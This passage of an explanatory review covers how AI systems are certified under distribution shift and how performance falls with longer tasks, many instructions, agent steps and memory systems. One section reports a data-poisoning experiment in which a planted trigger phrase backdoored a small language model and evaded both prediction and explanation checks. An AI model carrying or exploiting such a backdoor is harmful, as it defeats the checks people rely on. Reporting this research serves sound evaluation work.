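Here opt is the lowest error that any network of the chosen type can reach on the training distribution, and ε is a margin the developer chooses in advance. The term λ is large if no single network can do well on both the training and deployment distributions. The bound applies only to a model trained with the paper's algorithm, so an assessor can't use it for an arbitrary commercial product.

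The bound also holds only if the new inputs pass a test. The developer collects inputs from deployment, without needing the correct answers, and checks whether their averages, spreads and more complicated statistics match those of the training data. If they don't match, the bound isn't guaranteed. An increase in night fog from 2% to 15% could well fail this test, leaving the operator without a bound when one was needed. If the inputs match but the correct answers have changed, the inputs still pass. The bound still holds, but λ is large and the developer can't measure it from inputs alone.

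### Floors on answered cases only

A model can also avoid errors by declining to answer, which researchers call selective prediction. If the vision model abstains whenever there is fog at night, it answers 85% of cases in the new region and gets 96.2% of those right. The requirement also needs to set a minimum share of cases the model must answer, or the model could reject the difficult ones, as with IDx-DR's photographs. The operator needs a fallback for cases the model declines, such as stopping the vehicle or asking a person.

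In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to certify such systems. Their certificate covers precision (the share of answered cases that are correct) separately for each "reporting unit", which could be a software tool, a content rule or a group of patients. The procedure has four steps.

1. The developer fixes the reporting units, a score for how reliable each prediction seems, and the order in which to try thresholds on that score.
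2. The tester draws a fresh sample of cases with known correct answers.
3. In each unit, the tester starts with a strict threshold and calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate among the answered cases. If the bound is within the limit, the tester tries a looser threshold, and stops at the first failure.
4. The unit uses the last threshold that passed. If none passed, the system doesn't answer any cases in that unit.

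The procedure limits the chance that any certified unit is worse than its target to, for example, 5%. This guarantee assumes that the sample and the cases in use come from the same distribution.

A safe system can fail to get a certificate because the sample is too small. Priye and colleagues calculated how many answered cases a system with 5% errors needs for an 80% chance of certification at a precision of 90%. One unit needs 179 cases. With 50 units, each needs 450, because the 5% risk of a wrong certificate then applies to all of them together. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the 10% limit, each of the 50 units needs 13,407 cases.

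Developers can lessen this drawback by merging units. In simulations where the true error rates were known, the best merging raised the share of cases the system answered by 15.7 percentage points compared with giving each unit a similar amount of data. A planner that had to estimate the error rates gained only 0.5 points. Choosing between candidate groupings on separate data raised the gain to 6.0 points, but the median gain was close to zero, and randomly ordered groupings did nearly as well.

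Merging is not always acceptable, because a hospital may need a separate guarantee for each group of patients. For home-assistant requests in 18 named scenarios, forbidding merges across scenarios lowered the share of answered requests by 17 to 25 percentage points. On average, fewer than six of the 18 scenarios then had any certified answers.

The table shows how much four other systems could answer. The last column requires a certificate for each of the smallest units.

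| Task | Correct if it answers everything | Answered at 80% precision | Answered at 90% precision | Answered at 90% precision, smallest units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools | 83% | 79% | 17% | 9% |
| Blocking toxic comments | 89% | 100% | 97% | 85% |
| Classifying skin lesions | 86% | 100% | 52% | 46% |
| Recommending films | 76% | 65% | 32% | 4% |

The tool-calling model was Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small language model from 2024, and there were only 753 test records, so a better model and more data should do better. The model made only single calls, so the result doesn't show whether a long series of calls would be safe. Still, the tool-calling and film systems would both fail a requirement to answer at least half of the cases with 90% precision.

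### What happens to the certificate after a shift

Priye and colleagues then changed the inputs for a system that sorts requests to a virtual assistant into categories. Requests that fit none of the categories, called "out of scope", made up 6.25% of the data used for certification. When the researchers raised this share to 30%, precision under the old thresholds fell to 75.3%, below the 90% target.

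A developer who knows the new share of out-of-scope requests can reweight the old data to match it. One way is to keep all the out-of-scope requests and randomly discard others until the out-of-scope share reaches 30%, which would leave about 208 of 1,000 requests. Reweighting with the exact new share brought precision back up to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. When the developer had to estimate the share from unlabelled data, the system answered 68.7% of requests, but its precision was 86.7%, which missed the target. In both cases, the system would have failed a requirement for 90% precision with at least half of requests answered.

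Reweighting fails completely if the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same. It gives more weight to inputs that have become more common, and here none have, so every weight stays at 1 and the thresholds don't change. The researchers simulated such a shift by turning some of the system's confident correct answers into errors. With 5% of them changed, the developer needed newly labelled data to reach 91.3% precision, and the system answered 51.7% of requests. With 10% changed, the system got no certificate in any run, even with new labels, probably because about one in ten of even its most confident answers was now wrong and a stricter threshold couldn't raise precision to 90%.

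This simulation is harsh because it puts the errors where the score is most trusted, but it also shows that a small change can easily go undetected. The researchers' monitor checked the system at 40 points and obtained the correct answers to 5% of requests. When they changed 2.5% of the confident answers, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. A change of this size adds two or three errors per 100 labelled answers, which could easily be chance.

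### Testing on new devices, people and dates

A tester can include real changes in the test instead of calculating what a shift might do. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) did this in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, using smartphones that find their position underground from the Earth's magnetic field. Rock and ore distort the field slightly, and a neural network learns the pattern at each place. The distortions are about as small as the phones' measurement errors, so the network could easily learn the quirks of a particular phone.

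The researchers walked through a historic silver mine in Germany with three phones and divided the route into sections of about 25 m. Together, the sections and directions of travel defined 95 places to recognise. The researchers trained the same 112 network designs with three ways of choosing the test data. After 34 months, they retested networks from the first campaign without retraining them. The table shows the median precision, averaged over places.

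| Test data | Median precision |
|---|---|
| Random part of the same recordings | 99.2% |
| A phone that was absent from training | 79.7% |
| A phone and a person absent from training | 53.2% |
| 34 months later, with a newer phone model and the same absent person | 34.3% |

The last figure covers only the 42 places the researchers could still reach. It comes from the networks they tested in the first campaign on a phone and person absent from the training data.

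The random test was too easy because the network used overlapping stretches of recording. With the longest stretches and the smallest steps, neighbouring stretches shared 99.86% of their measurements, so nearly identical data ended up in both training and test. The random test was also a poor guide to choosing a design. Once the researchers left out designs that had learned almost nothing, the ranking in the random test had no clear relationship with the ranking on new phones or people. For example, adding data on the phone's tilt improved results in the random test but usually made them worse when the phone or person changed.

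It is harder to tell how much of the later fall was due to time. For networks that used all three components of the magnetic field, precision with a new phone and person was 65.6% in the first campaign. After 34 months, it was 18.7% over all 95 places, a drop of 47 percentage points. Half of that drop came from the 53 places that nobody could visit, where the networks could not be right. Over the other 42 places, precision was 42.2%, a drop of 23.4 points.

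Some of the remaining drop came from the test itself, because the markers along the route had been removed and the researchers had to reconstruct their positions. If a neighbouring section also counts as correct, precision rises to 63.6%, 2.1 points below the original figure. But this looser scoring would also help random guessing, which would account for about half of the gain. Platte and colleagues therefore claim only that changes in the magnetic pattern lowered precision by at most 23 points.

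They also propose a rule for deciding whether to deploy such a system. Training involves chance, so the same design produces a different network each time. The rule requires the 5% quantile, the precision that 95% of repeat trainings exceed, to be at least five or ten times what guessing would achieve. A tester needs at least 59 repeat trainings to put a 95% confidence bound on this quantile, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure rule, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. The study used between 71 and 299 repeats for the designs it judged this way. Running 59 would take about 22 hours on one graphics processor.

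In one design, 34 of 77 training runs collapsed, producing networks that always named the same place. The design's average precision was still 32.5%, far above guessing, but its 5% quantile was 0.03%, so it fails the rule. The rule can miss rarer problems. Another design usually reached about 94%, but 8 of its 282 training runs reached only about 70%, too few to affect the 5% quantile.

The main candidate passed after 34 months, with a 5% quantile of 39.2% against a limit of 23.8%, which was set at ten times guessing. That limit is low for a system that might guide someone out of a mine. Among the wrong answers, the median distance from the true place was four sections, or roughly 100 m, and more than 5% were over 20 sections away. The candidate would probably have failed a requirement based on what a rescue team needs.

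Repeat trainings matter most when the maker will retrain the system. An authority that certifies one finished network can test that network directly. For the main candidate, precision varied much more between places than between trainings, and the later test had only two walks. An assessor would probably have learned more from additional walks with more people than from further repeat trainings.

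### When several things change at once

Changes often occur together, like the glare and scratched lens in the braking example. For such cases, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, propose a "competence envelope", the set of conditions in which a model's predictions are reliable enough and explanations of those predictions are faithful enough. They consider four kinds of stress: changing inputs, too little training data, contaminated data and limited computing resources.

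The main proof shows that two models can make the same predictions in every test and still behave differently in use. Suppose no test image contains a certain sticker. One model ignores the sticker, and the other always misreads a stop sign that has it. Both give the same answers on every test image, so no statistic calculated from those answers can distinguish them. An examiner who looks inside the models could see that one responds to the sticker. A second proof extends this to features that are very rare in the test rather than absent.

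They also prove that the competence envelope exists if both measures change continuously and are good enough under normal conditions. The proof doesn't show that the envelope is large enough to be useful. The envelope has a simple boundary only under the further assumption that more stress never improves either measure.

The experiments suggest that predictions and explanations can fail separately. One model predicted which of 30,066 Telegram messages about war people would forward most. It gave sets of possible answers that were supposed to contain the right one 90% of the time. The actual share fell from 93% to 82% as the news changed between January and May 2026, but a shortage of training data hardly affected it. The explanations' drift from a reference explanation hardly changed over time, but it rose from 0.13 with 4,000 training messages to 0.33 with 300. Shakhovska and colleagues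 found similar patterns on Reddit posts and with several other types of model.

The evidence that checking explanations catches hidden faults is weaker. In one experiment, researchers planted a rare cue in the training messages, which let an attacker make 88% of chosen messages look popular. Validation accuracy rose from 73% to 89%, so the attack looked like an improvement. Explanation drift also rose, from 0.10 to 0.18, but the poisoned model would still have passed under the Telegram experiment's limit of 0.20. When the researchers planted a trigger phrase in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time, and checks of both predictions and explanations on clean messages missed it.

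For combined stresses, the researchers conjectured that the envelope shrinks faster than the separate effects would suggest. They modelled the remaining safety margin as

g = g₀ − aσ − bρ − cσρ

where σ and ρ are the strengths of two stresses and a positive c means that they make each other worse. They tested a similar formula for prediction errors by combining too little training data with wrong labels. The estimates of c were −0.03 for Telegram, −0.03 for Reddit and +0.03 for a breast-cancer dataset, and none showed a significant extra effect. The errors roughly added up, so the strongest version of the conjecture failed.

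That result shouldn't reassure anyone about glare and scratches, because a shortage of training data and wrong labels affect how a model learns, whereas glare and scratches affect the input it receives in use. The envelope can also shrink sharply even if errors only add up. If one stress makes the predictions unreliable and another makes the explanations unreliable, few conditions remain in which both are acceptable. The idea that one formula could predict this across different uses is still a conjecture, so a regulator would have to test the important combinations of stresses directly.

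Shakhovska and colleagues also used signs of stress to decide when a model should abstain. When the models answered only the half of cases that seemed safest, their error rates fell from 29% to 19% on Telegram and from 32% to 23% on Reddit. Even then, neither model would meet a 10% limit on errors. They also found that a model's confidence could be a poor guide. In a system that combined text with data about the author, they damaged the text input, and the part that read it made wrong predictions with high confidence. Giving more weight to the more confident part gave an error rate of 45%, no better than simple averaging, while weighting by signs of stress gave 31%.

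### Changes that nobody named, measured or bounded

All of these requirements depend on someone having anticipated the change. Floors for named conditions cover only the listed conditions, and floors at measured levels cover only disturbances that someone can measure. A worst-case floor needs a limit on how much the inputs can change, and a certificate for answered cases needs a sample that resembles actual use. Testing with new phones and people doesn't show how the system would perform in a new mine.

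Hodge and colleagues describe a software module that expects temperatures in Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. The module would read a mild day of 20 °C as 68 °C. This fault wouldn't appear on a list of weather conditions, and if it affected every input, the total-variation distance could be close to 1 and the worst-case guarantee close to zero. A vehicle meant to drive anywhere has the whole world as its operating envelope, so no list of conditions could be complete.

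A detector for unusual inputs might flag a temperature of 68 °C, but it would miss the new cut-off for high blood pressure. Only comparing the system's answers with new correct answers could reveal that change.

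## Does AI performance fall under repeated use?

A system's inputs can also change because people keep using it. In experiments published in 2026, performance fell under every kind of repeated load, although the models' weights did not change. The losses came from the amount of work in a single request, the accumulated text, or the memory system around the model. Many of the steepest falls were in small models or models from 2024, and newer models avoid some of them.

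### More instructions at once

A model can become much less likely to follow all of its instructions even if it gets only slightly worse at each one. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o followed a single formatting instruction 94% of the time. With ten instructions at once, it followed each one 85% of the time but followed all ten in only 21% of answers. The 21% is close to 0.85¹⁰, or 20%, so most of the fall came from failures compounding across the ten instructions. A requirement therefore has to state whether its threshold applies to each instruction or to the whole answer. The result also depends on the checking method, since the share of answers that followed all ten instructions appeared to be 66% when a language model checked them instead of a program.

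It is hard to tell from such tests how much the model itself got worse, because one instruction can make another harder to follow. In one set of coding tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept every line under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time when five other style rules also applied. The extra rules may have made short lines harder to write.

Kutomanov designed a test without this problem. The model receives a meaningless text of one-syllable nouns and a list of rules such as "replace lake with stone". No rule affects a word that another rule uses, so the rules can't conflict. A program works out the correct text and checks every replacement. Kutomanov sent 2,958 requests to GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, with 1 to 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words. This gave 642,430 replacements to check.

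The result is an "instruction capacity", the number of rules at which the share of correct replacements falls to a required level while every other kind of load is at its minimum. At a 95% level, GPT-4o mini's capacity was 37 to 38 rules when few words needed replacing and 18 to 19 when every word did. A regulator could require a minimum capacity, such as 30 rules at 95%.

However, the model's capacity of 18 rules is a poor guide to its performance under heavier use. In one comparison, a text contained only eight distinct words, each with its own rule, and the model got about half of the replacements right. With 256 rules, all nine answers completely lost the structure of the text, and Kutomanov left them out of the calculation.

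The calculated limit of 38 rules may be too low. Kutomanov measures performance in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct replacement, so 95% corresponds to about 2.9. The fitted formulas start from almost 19 under minimal load, and going from one rule to 38 lowers the log-odds for the last rule by only about 2.8. This would leave hardly any errors, so a tester who gave the model 38 rules under minimal load might see far fewer than 5%. The limit seems to be so low because the capacity method assigns a penalty to each added rule and adds up the penalties. Someone should compare the capacity with direct counts of errors before an authority uses it as a pass mark.

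Each doubling of the rule list cut the odds of a correct replacement by about a third. The odds were about equal for the first eight rules, but more than 60% lower for rules 65 to 128. Newer and larger models can handle more instructions, but not without limit. In IFScale, another test that Kutomanov reviews, 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them.

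### Longer answers

In Kutomanov's test, the length of the answer affected accuracy much more than the length of the rule list. The model did well at the start of an answer, but after a certain point, each doubling of a word's position cut the odds of a correct replacement about 14-fold. At this rate, a model with a 99.9% chance of getting a replacement right at the 1,000th word would have a 98.6% chance at the 2,000th, 83% at the 4,000th and 25% at the 8,000th, so a test with short answers would miss nearly all of the decline.

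Applying the capacity definition to position in the answer gives a separate measure, fatigue capacity, which is the point at which accuracy falls to the required level. Two models could both hold 40 rules at once, but one could apply them correctly for ten times as long.

Kutomanov suggests that accuracy falls because the rule list at the start of the prompt gets further away as the answer grows, but has not tested this. Longer source texts also lowered accuracy early in the answer, but made hardly any difference later because position in the answer mattered so much.

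A similar decline occurs in ordinary writing. In LongGenBench, which Kutomanov also reviews, models wrote long texts in parts, such as a diary with an entry for each week. Qwen2-72B wrote 94% of the required parts when the target length was 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 66% when it was 32,000. About 45% of the long answers became repetitive. But the 32,000-token task also had more parts, so length was not the only difference.

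*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect this kind of decline while the model is still writing. Its Fatigue Index combines three signals from inside the model.

- **Attention to the prompt** is the weight that the model's last layer gives to the prompt when it chooses the next token. A fall suggests that the model is making less use of its instructions.
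- **Entropy** describes how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. Very low entropy often goes with repetition, and very high entropy with indecision.
- **Drift** is the distance between the model's current internal state and its state at the end of the prompt.

The researchers score each signal from 0 to 1, where 1 is worst, and weight the three scores by 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, for example, would give an index of 0.595.

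Across nine models, the index separated degraded answers from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.95, meaning a randomly chosen degraded answer would have a higher index than a randomly chosen sound one 95% of the time. Longer prompts made the index rise earlier. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision, a common way to save memory, made entropy less stable, so an assessor should test the compressed version that people will use.

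The evidence covers only models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. One of the experiments on prompt length followed only 60 tokens of output, or roughly 45 words. The index can also rise when nothing is wrong. A model divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens so far, so the prompt's share tends to shrink even in a good long answer. An outside assessor couldn't calculate the index for most commercial models, because the calculation requires access to their internal states.

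### More turns and steps

Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, in which models answered questions about images over 20 turns and received up to six requirements that applied for the rest of the conversation. On average, three models met 81% of the requirements at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth. They had more requirements to meet by the twentieth turn, so these results don't isolate the effect of conversation length.

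SEQUOR, a 2026 test in the same review, comes closer to isolating the effect of repeated use. Even with only one requirement to follow, compliance fell by more than 11% over 50 turns. However, the language model used as the judge rejected 11.5% of correct answers. If it did so more often as the conversations got longer, some of the measured decline would be due to judging errors.

Agents face a harder version of this problem because each step often depends on the one before. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on four artificial tasks in 10,664 runs. In three of the tasks, the agent tracked account balances, a changing variable or edits to a string. In the fourth, it followed a hidden chain by using a tool to inspect each item, which revealed the next. The table shows how often four of the models completed the chain.

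| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

None of the nine models completed more than a third of the 16-step chains. All the percentages are consistent with 15 runs per model and chain length. With 15 runs, the 95% confidence interval for 13% would be about 4% to 38%, and the apparent recovery of Qwen2.5-7B could be partly chance. Eight of the models came out in 2024, and the ninth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is a small model from 2025, so the results are not an estimate of how current agents would perform.

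Mittal concludes that success follows a geometric law, in which an agent that gets each step right with probability r completes H steps with probability rᴴ. This formula fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but it doesn't match the results in the table well. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at eight steps. With a constant chance of error, it should have succeeded 76% of the time at sixteen steps, but it completed only 13%, a drop that a test ending at eight steps would not have shown.

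The paper's projections to longer tasks don't follow from its formula either. Mittal reports a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100. But the formula gives about 2% at 8 steps (0.61⁸) and practically zero at 100 (0.61¹⁰⁰). No single value fits both projections, since 42% at 8 steps requires a per-step reliability of 0.90 and 24% at 100 steps requires 0.986.

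Mittal doesn't show the calculation, but averaging over different models and tasks could produce such figures. Suppose four of ten combinations of model and task get 99% of steps right and the other six get 36% right. The average success rate per step is 61%, but the average success rate over 8 steps is 37%, because the four good combinations succeed 92% of the time and the others almost never do. If the 42% is an average of this kind, it doesn't describe any particular system and can't be used to predict how one will perform.

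A similar pattern appears in repeated attempts at the same tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier result in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt but succeeded on all eight attempts 25% of the time. If every attempt had independently had a 61% chance of success, all eight would have succeeded about 2% of the time, so the model probably solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

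Mittal also argues that agents become more error-prone during a run. Accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But agents rarely recovered from an error, so the last third includes many runs that had already gone wrong. Accuracy would therefore fall even if the chance of a first error stayed constant. To test whether that chance rises during a run, an analyst would need the hazard rate, which counts only runs that haven't yet failed.

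The number of operations seems to matter even without a conversation. When Mittal put all the operations of a task into a single prompt, success started lower than in a conversation, but adding operations reduced it at about the same rate. Part of the loss therefore comes from the model's limited ability to carry out many dependent operations. Another part comes from the link between the model and its tools. In 21% of runs, the agent produced at least one output that the surrounding software couldn't parse as a valid action, and this was more common in longer runs.

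Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 more realistic tasks in software, web research and document processing, and collected 23,392 runs. The tasks would take a person anywhere from five minutes to two hours or more. In software, the average score, which gives credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

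This difference suggests that duration alone doesn't determine the loss. The longest software tasks were also a different kind of work. A short task might be to fix one function, and a very long one to convert a whole program from Python 2 to Python 3. The experiment shows that models do worse on larger software tasks, but not that a system gets worse with use.

The researchers also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress. They counted one when an agent's five most recent tool calls suddenly became much more varied, and found meltdowns in up to 19% of a model's runs. The most capable models had the highest rates, which the researchers attribute to these models' more ambitious plans. The researchers' definition of a meltdown includes getting stuck in a loop, but their measure would miss an agent that calls the same tool over and over, because its calls don't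 vary.

### More sessions

An agent that works over many sessions usually relies on a memory system, software that stores information from earlier conversations and supplies it later. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a test of how such agents change over time. The paper compares ten memory systems and six models in more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each.

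In the main experiment, a simulated user mentions facts such as a library membership number during the first eight sessions. Later sessions add similar facts about other people and change some of the user's own details. At ten points between sessions 8 and 50, the researchers ask the agent about the facts, and a program checks the answers. They describe four ways the agent can fail.

| Kind of ageing | What happens | One of the larger losses |
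|---|---|---|
| Compression | Facts disappear when the system shortens its memory | 97% of facts missing by session 50 |
| Interference | Similar facts crowd out the right one | Accuracy on facts still in memory down 48 percentage points |
| Revision | The agent gives an outdated value | 87% of changed facts |
| Maintenance | A change to the system removes stored facts | 64 percentage points more facts lost than without the change |

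No memory system did best on all four. Systems that kept everything lost no facts but often gave outdated answers. Systems that repeatedly rewrote a short summary tracked changes better but lost facts that had never changed.

The table compares three models to show how much of the loss a better model can remove. It gives the share of factual questions each model answered correctly at sessions 8 and 50. GPT-4o mini is the 2024 model that Kutomanov tested, and the other two are much newer.

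| Memory | GPT-4o mini | gpt-6-luna | claude-haiku-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history in the prompt | 93% → 8% | 100% → 94% | 97% → 97% |
| A search through the stored history | 95% → 58% | 99% → 62% | 98% → 69% |
| Notes that the model edits itself | 48% → 19% | 90% → 87% | 97% → 92% |
| The latest session plus a short summary of older ones | 52% → 7% | 49% → 2% | 91% → 8% |

When the prompt included the whole history, the decline occurred almost entirely in older models. Fifty sessions came to about 122,000 tokens, which nearly filled GPT-4o mini's limit of 128,000. A stronger model, gpt-6-sol, answered 99% of the test questions from the full history. An assessor who relied on GPT-4o mini's results would badly underestimate current models.

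The newer models helped much less when the memory system decided what they saw. A search that returns ten passages can miss the right one, however capable the model is. The summaries could be only about 2% as long as the history they covered, so they lost most facts under every model in the table. In these cases the memory system causes the loss, so a certificate for the model alone wouldn't cover it.

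One of the researchers' case studies shows how such a loss happens. In session 4, the user mentioned once their loyalty to a certain skincare brand. By session 30, this fact had moved from the middle of the agent's summary to near the end. The next rewrites went over the word limit, so the software cut off the end of the summary, including this fact.

Upgrading the model can make a system lose stored facts. When the researchers replaced claude-haiku-4.5 with the newer claude-haiku-5.5 at session 30, the system that summarised older sessions lost 64 percentage points more of its stored facts than it did without the change. The newer model was worse at keeping facts in a short summary. But switching from GPT-4o mini to gpt-6-luna helped the system in which the model edits its own notes keep more facts. An assessor therefore can't assume that a better model makes a system with an existing memory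 more reliable.

Some losses remain even when a newer model has the full history. The researchers changed some facts up to 30 times over 200 sessions and gave gpt-6-luna all the sessions. It named the current value 94% of the time after 6 versions and 83% after 30. Its accuracy at counting the versions fell from 92% to 6%. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping such counts in a structured record that the system updates each time, instead of working them out from old text.

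Users may not notice the decline. As similar facts accumulated, agents that searched the stored history rarely answered "I don't know" and increasingly gave another person's details. The agents also did worse when they had to use a fact in a task, such as writing to the user's nutritionist, than when they answered a direct question, and most of the failed drafts still looked complete.

AgingBench uses artificial conversations, and its main experiment had at most 18 histories for each combination of model and memory, which were not fully independent. It also packed 200 sessions' worth of competing facts into 50 sessions. The rate of decline per session could therefore be quite different in normal use, although the comparison between memory systems is still informative.

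### Can a reset restore performance?

Whether starting a new session helps depends on the cause of the performance loss. A new session clears the context but not the memory. It also doesn't shorten a large request, so GPT-4o mini would have the same difficulty with a long list of rules in a new session as in an old one.

The best evidence that performance can recover comes from giving the model the right information again. In MMMT-IF, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22 percentage points. The models could meet many of the requirements but had trouble finding them in a long conversation. In SEQUOR, replacing a requirement halfway through a conversation returned compliance to its initial level, but compliance then fell faster than before.

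Zhu and colleagues found something similar with stored facts. When they gave gpt-6-luna only the original passages it needed and similar passages about other people, it answered 97% to 98% of the questions correctly at session 50, which is strong evidence that the model itself had not degraded. When they mixed the same passages into the agent's usual context, the error rate was 2% to 20%, depending on the memory system. The other text in the context can therefore cause errors even when the right facts are present.

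These experiments also show why different systems may need different repairs for the same error. In one case, six of seven memory systems named another person's bank when asked about the user's. Three answered correctly once the researchers supplied the relevant entries from the system's own memory, so their search had failed. The other three needed the original conversation because they had not stored the fact properly, so a better search would not have helped. The researchers knew which passages to supply, so the experiment identifies the fault but does not provide a repair that an operator could use.

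Removing old text from an agent's context can make its performance worse. Mittal tested a shortened context that kept only a summary of the agent's current state and the most recent turns. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by 50% with the shortened context and by about 36% with the full history. Mittal takes this as evidence that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. But the shortened context also left out some of the agent's own earlier work, so the test shows that this kind of trimming is harmful, not whether a very long context would be harmful too.

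Adding a memory isn't a reliable fix either. Khanal and colleagues tested ten models with and without one, and on long tasks the memory made no difference or lowered the score for every model. The models may have had trouble using the extra notes, much as the agents in AgingBench had trouble with irrelevant text in their context.

None of these experiments tested a full reset of an agent after long use. Zhu and colleagues leave deleting stored memory to future work. A tester could put the same questions to the agent in its current session, in a new session with the old memory, and in a new session with an empty memory. If the agent did better in the second test than in the first, the accumulated context would be the cause of the decline. If it did better only in the third, the cause would be the stored memory. The questions would have to include all the information needed to answer them,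 since an agent with an empty memory would lack details such as the user's library number.

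## How can a minimum be set for long or repeated operation?

An agent that completes 90% of its ten-hour jobs might have about a 1% chance of failing in every hour, or it might fail only in the tenth hour, in one run out of ten. In the second case, an operator who always stopped it after nine hours would see no failures. A minimum for long operation therefore has to state how long the system must keep working as well as how often it must succeed.

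Engineers describe failure over time with two quantities. The survival curve, S(t), gives the share of runs that have not failed by time t. The hazard rate is the rate of failure among runs that are still going. If 900 of 1,000 runs have survived five hours and 45 of them fail in the next hour, the hazard in that hour is 5%.

A regulator can set a minimum share of runs that must last ten hours, or limit the failure rate in each hour among the runs that reach it. The hourly limit would catch the agent that fails in its last hour, but it takes more testing. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that the failure rate in the tenth hour is below 1% takes 299 runs that reach that hour, and all of them must complete it without failing.

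### Three curves through the same point

Testers rarely have enough data to see the whole curve, so they fit a formula to the data they have. These three are common.

| Curve | Share that succeed at length t | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 2^(−t/h) | Stays the same |
| Weibull | exp(−(t/s)^κ) | Falls if κ is below 1, rises if κ is above 1 |
| Log-logistic | 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β) | Falls if β is 1 or less; rises and then falls if β is above 1 |

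Here h is the length at which half the runs succeed, and s sets the scale of the Weibull curve. The shape κ and the slope β determine how the success rate changes with length. A Weibull curve with κ = 1 has a constant hazard.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the log-logistic curve to compare agents. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's success from that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Here t is the time a person needs for the task, so an agent might finish a "two-hour" task in ten minutes.

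Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of 10 hours. The table shows the longest tasks it could complete at other success rates, if its log-logistic slope were 0.8 or its Weibull shape 0.6.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 91 minutes | 38 minutes | 26 minutes |
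| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 31 seconds |

For the last row, the constant-hazard figure is 600 minutes × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or 600 × 0.0145. The log-logistic figure is 600 × 99^(−1/0.8), and the Weibull figure is 600 × 0.0145^(1/0.6). The curves agree at 50% but differ 17-fold at 99%, so a 50% figure alone does not determine a high-reliability minimum. At 99.9% the Weibull curve gives 0.7 seconds, which is too short for almost any task.

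Testing at the task length specified in the requirement is safer. On tasks of 8.7 minutes, the three curves predict failure rates of 1%, 3.3% and 5.3%. In a test with 299 different tasks, that would be about 3, 10 or 16 failures.

Real data also depart from all three formulas. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as task length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the required length from 3 to 30 minutes would therefore make a requirement only slightly stricter, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours would make it much stricter.

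### The dispute over half-lives

Regulators need to know whether an agent's hazard rises or falls during a task. If it rises, they could limit how long an agent works without a restart. If it falls, the same limit could do harm, because every restart would return the agent to the period when its hazard is highest.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard is roughly constant, which would give each agent a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord suggested that the hazard is roughly constant because a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and the agent has to succeed at all of them.

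A constant hazard rate fitted METR's 2025 data quite well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which a constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error, and he presented the model as a rough fit to one set of tasks.

People's success rates didn't fit the model. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, but a half-life of 1.5 hours predicts only 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord gave this prediction as 6.25% because he halved the success rate each time the task length doubled instead of every 1.5 hours, so the misfit is larger than he thought.

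Hamilton (2026) then fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in a blog post. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, which suggests that the hazard falls during a task. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but it didn't fall faster during a task.

This changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant half-life. He also warned that it wasn't possible to tell from the data which curve to use. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven of Hamilton's models and the log-logistic curve for seven others, but the 99% horizon from the fitted Weibull curves was a twentieth of the log-logistic figure. Ord called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

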